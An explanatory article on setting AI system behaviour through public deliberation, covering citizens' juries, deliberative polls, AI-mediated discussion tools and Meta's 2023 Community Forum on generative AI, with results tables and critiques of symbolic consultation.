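# Public deliberation on how AI systems should behave before deployment, and when consultation is only symbolic

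## What does it mean to set an AI system's behaviour by public deliberation?

Public deliberation on AI behaviour asks citizens, or the people an AI system will affect, to learn about the system, listen to one another's reasons and then judge how it should behave. Charities, public bodies and AI companies have run such exercises since the late 2010s. Some can change a system's design, but others are only symbolic. A consultation is symbolic, regardless of anyone's intentions, if it cannot change the decision it is about or if the organiser does not let it.

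Take a city that plans to put an assistant on its benefits website. A claimant types a question about food aid or help with rent, and a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it) composes an answer from the city's guidance. Before the launch somebody has to decide:

- what the assistant may say about eligibility. It could quote the income limit and leave it there, or set the limit beside the wage the claimant mentioned and tell her that she probably qualifies.
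- what it must not infer about a claimant. Questions about childcare and a second income can hint at a new partner in the household, and phrasing can hint at nationality or illness. The model may draw such conclusions whether or not anyone asks for them.
- when it hands over to a caseworker, which means passing the conversation on or waiting for a human's approval before it acts. The trigger might be a request, a mention of eviction, or two pieces of guidance that conflict.
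- when it stops. It might go no further than the guidance does, and the city might switch off the whole service after a run of wrong answers.

Each decision produces a behaviour rule, which states what a system may say, what it must not infer, or what it must do when it should hand over or stop. Designers of existing tools have written some of these rules. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a chatbot in Los Angeles County that drew only on sources its makers had vetted. When a question fell outside those sources, it returned "I don't know the answer" or a link to the topic. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the civic technology organisation Code for America announced a tool for the US food-assistance programme SNAP. The tool explains policy and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker, according to Route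 Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). In both cases the answer goes to a caseworker rather than directly to the claimant. A city that lets claimants type their own questions loses that safeguard and has to write a rule to replace it.

### The places that fix behaviour

No single document contains an assistant's behaviour. It results from choices at seven places, and different people control them.

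| Place | What it settles for the benefits assistant | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Whether to build it at all, and whether it explains rules or assesses claims | Senior managers at the agency |
| Data | Which guidance it searches and which personal records it can see | The agency's product team; the model's developer for training data |
| Specification and training | General habits of honesty, caution and refusal | The model's developer |
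| Deployer's instructions | How it treats a request for advice, or a gap in the guidance | Engineers and content designers at the agency or its contractor |
| Output filters | Which draft answers never reach the claimant | The same engineers, with lawyers and security testers |
| Permissions to act | Whether it can open a case file, submit a form or change a payment | Agency managers and IT security staff |
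| Staff procedures | Who picks up a case after a handover, how fast, and who can switch the service off | Managers of the benefits service |

A specification is the developer's written account of how a model should behave. Developers also call it a constitution when they use it in training. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) explain in *Living constitutions* that the model first learns from answers revised to fit the text, and the text then replaces human ratings as the source of feedback for further training.

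*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, assigns a level of authority to every policy and instruction. When two conflict, the model is to follow the one with higher authority. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, bind everyone. Defaults apply unless the organisation building on the model or the user asks for something else. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*. It distinguishes between the company, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users, and it gives the company's official decision process the final say when they disagree about safety. Staff write and approve both documents. OpenAI lets any employee propose a change and takes public feedback, but a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

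A panel of the city's residents could change a default, such as how freely the assistant discusses a claimant's chances, if the city's engineers turned the panel's view into an instruction. The panel could not lift a hard rule. Even a perfect specification would not fully determine how the assistant behaves, since OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the rest of the product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

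Britain's GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance, shows most of what the deploying organisation controls. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's October 2025 record, *GOV.UK Chat*, names a Director of Products and Services as the responsible owner. Anthropic supplied the model, and the government team did no training. The team selected about 100,000 pages of content, after removing documents likely to contain personal data, and instructed the model to ignore what it had learned elsewhere. The chatbot makes no decisions and takes no actions for its users.

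Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes further layers around the model. A router sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, and the model picks a response strategy from a set that the team fixed beforehand. One guardrail blocks unsuitable questions and a second checks the draft answer. If the guidance doesn't fully answer a question, the user gets a partial answer. Content designers, lawyers and red teams (testers who try to make a system misbehave) advised on the guardrails, while members of the public took part as pilot users.

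Some rules are much easier to build into an AI system than others. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, because simple software can recognise those by their pattern. A model's guess that a claimant is pregnant has no such pattern, so a rule against it would probably require several teams to agree to give the model less data, instruct it not to make the guess, and check its drafts.

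### Deliberation, consultation and the main forms

In deliberation, people learn about a question, hear other views and the reasons for them, and then give a considered judgement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, distinguishes this from debate, where speakers try to win, from bargaining, and from "opinion giving", where people state a view without first having to learn or listen. Its *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* has helped to standardise the vocabulary.

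Opinion surveys are opinion giving in this sense, because individuals answer questions that the organiser wrote. User feedback comes from people who already use a product, so it misses people who are affected by the system but do not use it. It also tends to show whether a product is useful rather than how it should behave. Nearly 70% of the people who tried the GOV.UK Chat prototype in 2023 found it useful, but this left open whether it should respond to a request for advice. Open consultation accepts comments from anyone, but the OECD warns in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) that comment periods favour established organisations, which have the time to prepare a submission.

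Consultation is a wider term than deliberation, covering any request for views by a body that keeps the decision for itself, with or without deliberation. The two overlap when, for example, a jury deliberates on the evidence for four days and then gives an advisory report to the ministry that consulted it. The OECD distinguishes consultation, on an issue the government has already defined, from "engagement", in which citizens help to set the agenda. It acknowledges that the authorities often keep the final decision even under engagement.

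A whole population cannot spend days on briefing papers, so organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group that mirrors the population and deliberates on its behalf. They select it by sortition, a lottery balanced by age, sex, region and similar traits. In the common two-stage version, organisers invite a large number of people at random, then hold a second draw among those who volunteer to form the balanced group. Other organisers recruit directly from an affected community, the people a system will act on or draw conclusions about, whether or not they use it.

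A citizens' jury is a mini-public of roughly 12 to 50 people who hear evidence over several days and write recommendations. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center devised it in the United States in 1971. Citizens' assemblies are larger and meet for longer. The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in 1988, surveys a representative sample before and after briefing and discussion, ideally alongside a control group that gets neither. The poll's percentages and the jury's recommendations still have to be turned into instructions that an engineer can use.

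Some people would not count all of these exercises as public deliberation. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (Chwalisz), an OECD study of 289 cases, included a process only if it had at least one full day of face-to-face meetings, chose its participants at random, and was commissioned by a public authority that had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. An exercise that an AI company commissions for itself fails the last test, even if the discussion was good.

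### The case for public involvement and the case against

Advocates give two reasons, legitimacy and knowledge. On legitimacy, they point out that a developer's rules govern conversations with people who had no part in writing them. Beltoft and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. They add that a company that writes rules for use in every country is not fully accountable in any of them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) rejects the reply that Anthropic is at least deciding with care: "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that developers have begun to publish their behaviour guidelines in numbered versions, which lets people read the rules and object to them but gives them no part in adopting them.

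The argument from knowledge is more modest. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) maintains that diverse groups raise questions that internal teams working alone may miss. She has a stake in the claim, as associate director of the Stanford laboratory that helps to run several of the company exercises, but it is plausible. Research behind Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* found that people often look up their benefits on a bus, at a playground or in a break between jobs. A rule that sends every hard question to an office phone line looks safe to the engineer who writes it, but it doesn't help a claimant who has only ten minutes to get an answer.

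However, that finding came from ordinary user research, without deliberation. Any competent method of asking the right people will do if the aim is knowledge, but legitimacy requires a procedure that the people bound by the rules could accept. The two aims can also require different participants. For example, twelve caseworkers sat on an advisory council for the Los Angeles chatbot. They knew the work, but their role gave them no mandate to speak for claimants or the county's voters.

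The main argument against public involvement is that developers and agencies know what the system can do and are accountable when it goes wrong. Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to give weight to Anthropic's detailed guidelines because the company can see patterns across many interactions, emerging risks and legal constraints that no single conversation reveals. Their reasoning is addressed to the model, but it also applies to a group of thirty residents, who might forbid the assistant to infer anything from how a claimant writes and later discover that they had stopped it from replying in the claimant's own language. Beltoft and colleagues report a related fear, that citizens' contributions would degrade a constitution. They respond with a computer simulation of well-meaning and malicious participants, which tests the procedure but provides little evidence of what real citizens would write.

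There is a decent answer to the objection that citizens lack expertise. Members of parliament are not specialists in everything they legislate on either, as the OECD observes; they have advisers, and citizens can have them too. OpenAI also argues that making a model more intelligent would not settle which trade-offs it should make between values, and presumably engineers' expertise does not settle this either. The objection does show that people should not be asked to judge a system that nobody has explained to them.

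Assigning responsibility is harder. A citizens' jury disperses after its last session, so if the AI system gives a claimant bad advice, the city has to handle the appeal. The usual solution leaves the decision with the accountable body and asks it to respond to each recommendation with reasons. This keeps both responsibility and power with that body, so even a careful deliberation can end up as symbolic consultation.

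### From juries on automated decisions to company forums

In 2018 the RSA, a British charity, convened a citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people over four days on automated decision systems, meaning computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or a business. Jurors examined uses in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice, and were asked, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The RSA said it convened the jury because experts were debating AI ethics among themselves, in journals and at industry events. The AI company DeepMind paid for the jury, and the RSA published its account, *Democratising decisions about technology*, in October 2019.

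Companies then began to commission exercises about their own products. Meta started with a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation, with 257 people in five countries, and followed it with a forum on bullying in virtual worlds. In October 2023 it held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. That same month, Anthropic published its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model's constitution. OpenAI later surveyed the public about its Model Spec. Meta's October 2024 forum, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. By November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States had taken part in an industry-wide forum on agents, for which Siu lists Meta, Cohere, DoorDash,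 Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal as participants.

The remit, meaning the question participants receive and the limits on what they may recommend, changed over time. The RSA's question included the words "if any", so its jurors could answer that no conditions would be sufficient. In 2023 Meta asked what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users, and so assumed that the engagement would happen. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a similar, later complaint from Chwalisz about company exercises in general, that the laboratories still set the agenda and often keep key questions off it. Beltoft and colleagues, using Denmark as their example, would move the work to national, publicly minded model programmes in which citizens would keep revising the constitution after the first version.

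## Who takes part, and how does deliberation change what they say?

Once the remit is set, the organiser needs participants and a procedure that helps them think. A city planning an AI benefits assistant could hold a deliberative poll, which reports the opinions of a few hundred residents as percentages, or a citizens' jury, in which a few dozen residents write recommendations.

### How a deliberative poll works

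James Fishkin's laboratory sets out the method in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. For the benefits assistant, a poll with a control group would run like this:

1. The organiser draws a random sample of residents and surveys them. One question might be whether the assistant should tell a claimant that she probably qualifies.
2. The participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal.
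3. They meet, traditionally for a weekend. The organiser assigns them at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and experts and politicians who disagree with one another answer them in front of everyone.
5. The participants answer the original survey again.
6. The control group, a separate random sample, answers both surveys but gets no briefing and no discussion.

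The control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for telling the claimant rises from 40% to 60% among participants, and from 40% to 48% in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberating is (60 − 40) − (48 − 40), or 12 percentage points. The other eight points probably came from the news or something else that reached both groups. This comparison doesn't show whether the briefing, the discussion or the experts account for the estimated effect. The political scientists Fishkin and Luskin also give participants a questionnaire on arrival, which can help to show how far their opinions had moved before the discussions began.

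Deliberation can change people's answers considerably. In a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma minority, the share of participants who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while support for hiring more Roma police officers rose from 32% to 56%. However, agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease also rose, from 60% to 69%, so participants did not become more sympathetic in every respect. Stanford University, which collects fees on the polling method's trademark, reports "dramatic, statistically significant changes" in every poll so far. The results it publishes with that claim compare answers before and after deliberation but include no control group figures, so some of the shifts may have had other causes.

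Participants in a poll cannot rewrite the questions, so someone who thinks the assistant should ask the claimant's permission before commenting on her chances cannot record that view unless the organiser included it as an option. Meta's forum on generative AI and the 2025 industry-wide forum on agents both appear in Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, so this limit applies to much of what companies have learned from the public.

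### How a citizens' jury works

A jury starts with the two-stage lottery, for which Canadian and Australian organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations, as Česnulaitytė explains in *Models of representative deliberative processes*. The jurors spend their first sessions hearing and questioning witnesses. Facilitators then help them weigh the options and draft recommendations, and the group decides which to adopt. The larger citizens' assemblies usually decide by majority vote, often with a minority report for the losing views. Assembly members can commonly ask for more witnesses if they think something is missing, which is one reason organisers leave weeks between meetings.

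The averages below come from the OECD's collection of cases, which ends in October 2019. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* includes cost data for only 72 cases and none for deliberative polls.

| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' jury or panel | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 226 | 34 | 90 |
| Meeting days | 1.6 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| First to last meeting | A single block of days | 5 weeks | 47 weeks |
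| Average cost | No figure | About €66,600 | About €1.8 million |
| Product | Opinions, and how they changed | Recommendations | Detailed recommendations |

Preparation takes longer than the meetings. Chwalisz found that about half of the processes with known dates needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before participants first met, so a city that wants a jury should allow about four months.

Deliberation produces reasons and conditions that a survey would not, such as a rule that an AI assistant may estimate a claimant's chances only after she has confirmed her income. But it does not measure public opinion. If 20 of 34 jurors (59%) back a rule, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, even if the jury was chosen at random. With 226 people, it is about six points.

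### A jury on electricity cuts in Brussels

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) give a frank account of a jury they helped design. The jury considered an AI system that did not exist yet. During a brownout, when there is not enough electricity for everyone, the system would decide which households received power and how much.

Online and street campaigns recruited 100 volunteers, and a sortition algorithm selected a balanced group of 20 from them. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, twelve to the second and nine to the last, although the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends.

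Jurors spent about a third of the process learning. They heard evidence from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and took home a folder of readings in plain language. An outside organisation recruited the jurors and ran the sessions. The discussion followed an approach called guidance ethics, in which people identify whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, then set conditions for its use.

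Nobody had ever lived with such a system, so in the third session the researchers asked jurors for utopian or dystopian stories of up to 15 lines about life once it was running. The stories had to say when and where they took place, who was there and what was happening. The image generator DALL-E produced the pictures. In another exercise, the jurors compared two invented households and decided which should get power first. They had only a few details about each household, and the discussion became emotional as they appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equality.

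The jury ranked households and values, and agreed on seven principles. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged
- not cut anyone off without validating the situation
- exclude certain discriminatory data
- limit the data it collects and processes
- give access to its algorithms, in common language, so that people can audit them
- let users object, and take their objections into account.

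The third principle is close to a behaviour rule because it names an action and a condition for taking it, but an engineer would still need to know who validates the situation and how quickly. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the list as a whole resembled the abstract principles that expert committees write. One reason is that there was no dataset, model or deployment plan, so the organisers had no answers when jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide.

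The remit was a bigger problem. The researchers, who belonged to a project about AI, had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jurors still raised the question. According to Pop Stefanija and Heyman, they had implicitly concluded by the end of the household exercise that some dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve. This was arguably the jury's most important conclusion about the system, but none of the seven principles includes it.

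Pop Stefanija and Heyman still think juries are promising, and suggest repeating the process with a more mature technology. A working prototype would have answered many of the jurors' questions, but it would also have made it harder for them to recommend building nothing.

### Representative samples and affected communities

Everyone in Brussels could lose power in a brownout, so the population the jury was drawn from and the people affected were nearly the same. For most AI systems, these groups differ. All of a city's residents pay for a benefits assistant, but only some of them claim benefits, and the model may also make inferences about people who never use it, such as a claimant's partner. A representative sample of residents has the better claim to decide how much caution the public should pay for, but claimants better understand the harm a wrong answer can do.

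In the Sofia poll, a sample of the general population gave its views on where the Roma minority should live and how Roma children should go to school. Support for closing the Roma schools and busing their pupils to other schools rose from 42% to 66%. Perhaps that was wise, but most of the people who came to support the plan presumably had no children who would be bused.

Sortition does not solve this problem, because it gives a minority seats only in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 2% of the population can expect one seat on a jury of 50, and in a simple lottery the chance that it gets none is about 36% (0.98 to the power of 50). An organiser can reserve a seat for the group, but the person who fills it then has to speak for people who disagree among themselves, and the other 49 jurors can outvote her. Even a poll of 226 people would include only four or five members of the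 group. If participants sat ten to a table, at least 18 of the 23 tables would discuss the group without any of its members present.

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would give. This works well in a poll because the analyst can weight the answers to correct for it. If 40 of 226 participants belong to the 2% group, each of their answers counts for about a ninth of a person in the citywide result, and the organiser can also report those 40 people's answers separately. A jury's votes aren't weighted, so five seats out of 50 would give the group 10% of the votes. The organiser would have to defend that openly by arguing that the rule mainly affects those people.

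A separate panel lets members of the group work out what they think without having to explain themselves to everyone else. They can then send their findings, or a few delegates, to the main jury, but the jury may acknowledge this input without acting on it. Organisers often invite affected people only as witnesses, who can inform the jurors but have no vote.

A standing community body would suit AI systems particularly well because developers keep changing them after launch. Česnulaitytė describes one that a city could adapt. From 2015 to 2017, Toronto's planning division had a panel of 28 residents, chosen by lottery, who trained for four days and then met for 11 full days. A new group of 32 followed. Those members came from the general population, but a benefits agency could fill a similar body with claimants, who would remember what the agency promised the year before. Long service can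 turn members into insiders, however, so a term limit like Toronto's two years makes sense.

### Using AI to run the discussion

All of these remedies need more participants and facilitators, which is one attraction of using AI. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models can summarise, sort and moderate contributions at little extra cost per person, whereas even well-funded deliberative polls include only a few hundred people.

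Google DeepMind researchers built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, and named it after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In the standard procedure five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another:

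1. Each person writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes and holds a simulated election, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
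5. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member, who had some training and was promised a bonus, acted as mediator. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this is weak evidence about how the system compares with skilled facilitators.

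The researchers also measured agreement, as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. This suggests that searching for a shared statement moved people more than exposure to other views did. The AI may not have caused the rise, though, because views converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won.

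A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results over three one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. The machine replaces the drafting stage of a jury but not the learning stage, which is probably more important when the question is about an unfamiliar AI system.

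Critics worry most about minorities. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises their concern that a system searching for whatever most people will endorse may hide real conflicts of value, and that participants cannot contest how it represents them. Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But the weight measures only where a statement falls between agreeing and disagreeing, so a statement could keep a minority's position but omit its reasons. Outside judges found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority view. A group of five will also usually include no one from a community that makes up 2% of the population.

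Some of the machine's developers reply at more length in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They accept that the model may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, so they would let participants see and correct its predictions. They also accept that with 1,000 participants the statements might turn bland or reflect opinions that nobody held. They would divide the participants into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables in stages that anyone can inspect. Zaghouani would link every clause to the contributions behind it, let participants challenge it, and leave the final approval to humans. Both designs are plausible but are still proposals.

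The other main objection is that AI discourages people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in a deliberative event, randomly varying whether a human or an AI performed each one. Willingness to take part averaged about 4 and was 0.3 points lower for the AI versions. Expectations of quality fell by a similar amount. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises and structures arguments, which is much of what the Habermas Machine does. People who saw large benefits in AI, or few risks, responded to the AI versions with little or no drop in either measure.

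The respondents had only read about AI facilitation, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experience might win people over, as it seems to have done in the British experiments. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience. The effect is modest, but it matters more for a panel on AI than for one on bus routes, because it would tend to remove the people who worry about AI, who might well have asked for stricter rules.

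AI doesn't save participants much work either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they have just as much to read and write when the mediator is faster. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* offers a sensible way to choose which tasks to give AI. Transcription and translation take nothing valuable away from participants, but if a machine facilitates the discussion or makes sense of it for them, they no longer do the work that makes it deliberation. Translation could also bring in claimants whom an English-only meeting would exclude.

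### Where bias gets in

The way a briefing is written affects the discussion that follows. A briefing on the benefits assistant that opens with the queues at the office will prompt a different discussion from one that opens with a family who lost their rent money after a wrong answer, even if both contain the same facts. Deliberative polls publish their briefing materials, which at least lets outsiders check them for balance.

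Organisers also influence deliberation through their choice of experts. The Brussels organisers left out people from local energy-sharing schemes, partly for practical reasons and partly, as Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit, because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. The jurors therefore heard about computing and law, but not from anyone who had shared out electricity among neighbours. In Danish consensus conferences, an older model often used for new technology, participants have a preparatory weekend to work out what to ask the experts. That limits the organiser's influence over the agenda, but not over the choice of experts.

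Recruitment is harder to correct because organisers know little about the people who are missing. A panel of volunteers can be balanced by age, sex and region and still be unusually interested in the subject. The Brussels jurors reported an existing interest in AI or in civic processes, and more than half of those selected had dropped out by the final session. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment and OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec also filtered participants during recruitment. To check whether a panel on AI is skewed, an organiser could ask everyone invited, including those who decline or drop out, how much they trust AI, and publish the comparison.

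The usual safeguard, which Česnulaitytė recommends, is for the lottery and the sessions to be run by a body independent of the one that commissioned them. Private firms that specialise in participation ran 37% of the OECD's cases, and non-profit organisations another 29%. Independence protects the lottery better than the choice of question. In Brussels, the researchers told the facilitators which question to discourage, even though the facilitators worked for an outside organisation. Publishing those instructions along with the briefing would have let everyone see the limits of the exercise.

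Suspicion that a citizens' jury was biased can persist after the jury ends. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* describes how people came to see a South Australian jury on a nuclear waste facility as biased, and the state has not convened a citizens' jury since.

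## What have people decided an AI system may say?

Meta's forum on generative AI, a deliberative poll held on 28 and 29 October 2023, produced an unusually detailed record of what the public wants from chatbots. Its 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports the support for each one before and after deliberation.

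The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels, and each country deliberated separately. People received a 50-page information pack and joined two online sessions of about three hours, according to the news site Democracy Technologies, which observed the event. Software ran the discussions in groups of about ten, limiting each contribution to 45 seconds and nudging people who had not spoken. A panel of six experts took questions. The control group had 1,108 people.

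### What the participants wanted

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user doesn't know | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
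| Respond to emotional cues, if the user knows | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Inoffensive and predictable by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |
| An assistant may say things some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| An entertaining character may do so | 52 → 46 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 53 |
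| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

People cared more about whether users know they are talking to a chatbot than about how human it seems. When people were asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike, only Spain had a majority in favour (54%). In Germany, more people were opposed (45%) than in favour (40%).

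Participants disagreed about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is one. After deliberation, a single notice at registration was the most popular choice in every country, but it didn't win a majority in any of them. Americans had initially preferred a notice with every answer, but support for that fell from 34% to 19%, perhaps because people had imagined reading it every time. At most 5% in any country thought no notice was necessary.

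Majorities in all four countries approved of chatbots using peer-reviewed science, major news outlets, global authorities such as the World Health Organization, and organisations in the user's own country as sources. Between 62% and 75% wanted a chatbot to cite local media and national guidance even where these contradict its maker's values. Between 61% and 70% would let a chatbot draw on national organisations' perspectives unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups, but only 30% to 44% would allow this regardless of the organisations' records.

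Majorities also approved of international perspectives that conflict with local ones. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them, so a designer still doesn't know which to follow when the World Health Organization and a national health ministry disagree.

The wording also mattered, and a general permission got more support than a specific one. In Brazil, 64% agreed that people should be free to use chatbots however they want within the law, whether or not they know what they are dealing with. Only 38% agreed when the proposal mentioned romantic relationships, even though that version required users to know.

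### How much of the change came from deliberation

Before-and-after figures can be misleading without a comparison to the control group, whose ratings also changed. Among American participants, the average rating for humanlike chatbots that users know are AI rose by 0.1 points, but it rose by 0.4 in the control group, so deliberation may have limited the increase. In Spain, the only country where deliberation had a statistically significant effect on this rating, it rose by 0.9 among participants and 0.2 in the control group.

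Chang and colleagues compared 36 items in this way and found significant effects on eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. That makes 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation changed some opinions but made no measurable difference on most proposals.

Deliberation had its most consistent effect on views about chatbot memory. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, it turned people against chatbots that use past conversations without telling users, and towards chatbots that tell users and let them delete their history. The German results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

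Germany's figures as a whole need more caution. Before the event, German participants differed from their control group on 13 of the 36 items, and five of the country's eight significant effects are on those items. In all five cases, the gap between the groups had shrunk by the second survey, which tends to happen when the initial gap is partly due to chance.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which reuses the forum's data, describes the assignment to the forum and control groups as random, but attendance was not random. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who didn't want to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably dropped out mostly from the forum group.

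### Did the forum make people keener on AI?

NBC News, in *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, reported that after the event the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 78% to 82% in Brazil, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. This result is awkward for Meta, which sells advertising alongside its own chatbots. Meta chose the four countries, and its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and provided many of the experts, but NBC noted that the organisers did not name the committee's members or the experts.

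Chang and colleagues report these increases but give no control-group figure for this question, so we can't tell how much of the rise the forum caused. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, and trying one may have improved their view of AI more than the briefing did. The summary that a majority in each country saw AI positively is true of the second survey, but in the first, the American figure was 49.8%.

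Meta's summary is less reliable. Broxmeyer wrote for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". The matching figure comes from a knowledge quiz, where the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 39.5% to 60%. The largest change on any proposal was about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that deliberation increased support for using past conversations if people know about it. It did in Spain, but support slipped in Brazil and Germany, and in the United States the average rating rose no more among participants than in the control group.

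The organisers regard participants' more favourable view of AI as a point in the forum's favour. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Siu says that it "underscores the value of informed discussion", and Fishkin points out that the experts on the panels disagreed. They have a case, because participants also became more critical in some ways, which would be unlikely if the forum were simply promoting AI. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by 11 or 12 points in Spain and the United States, and the share of Germans who saw a risk to privacy rose by 10 points. Opposition to the covert use of conversations grew in every country.

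*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers some indirect support. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, most of them about policy proposals, including 34 from the forum. On the forum's questions, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the forum's American participants, while a control group that talked about travel showed no such pattern. A slant in Meta's briefing therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the changes. However, AI models are probably not neutral on how people should feel about chatbots.

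None of this addresses the complaint about the agenda. Canning Malkin, who researches citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of "who ultimately has power".

### What Meta did with the results

Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) promised a forum to "generate feedback" on the principles people wanted. Meta did not agree in advance on what would follow, and Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why the company was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, accepted that this was "a fair question" and said people would understandably want to see the company commit to using the results.

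In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, Meta says the forum's findings guided notifications that tell users about AI activity, shaped its strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped a team choose a "more neutral" default for AI agents. These claims are plausible, but Meta names no product, date or internal document for any of them, so an outsider cannot trace a particular change to the forum.

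Meta has given a more specific account of its earlier forum on the metaverse, which it says played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. Outsiders can check that the tool exists and when it appeared, but they have to take Meta's word for the forum's role. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly* (2023) was already describing the company's generative AI features a month before participants in the 2023 forum met, so a notification that appeared later might have come from the forum, from Meta's lawyers or from an existing plan.

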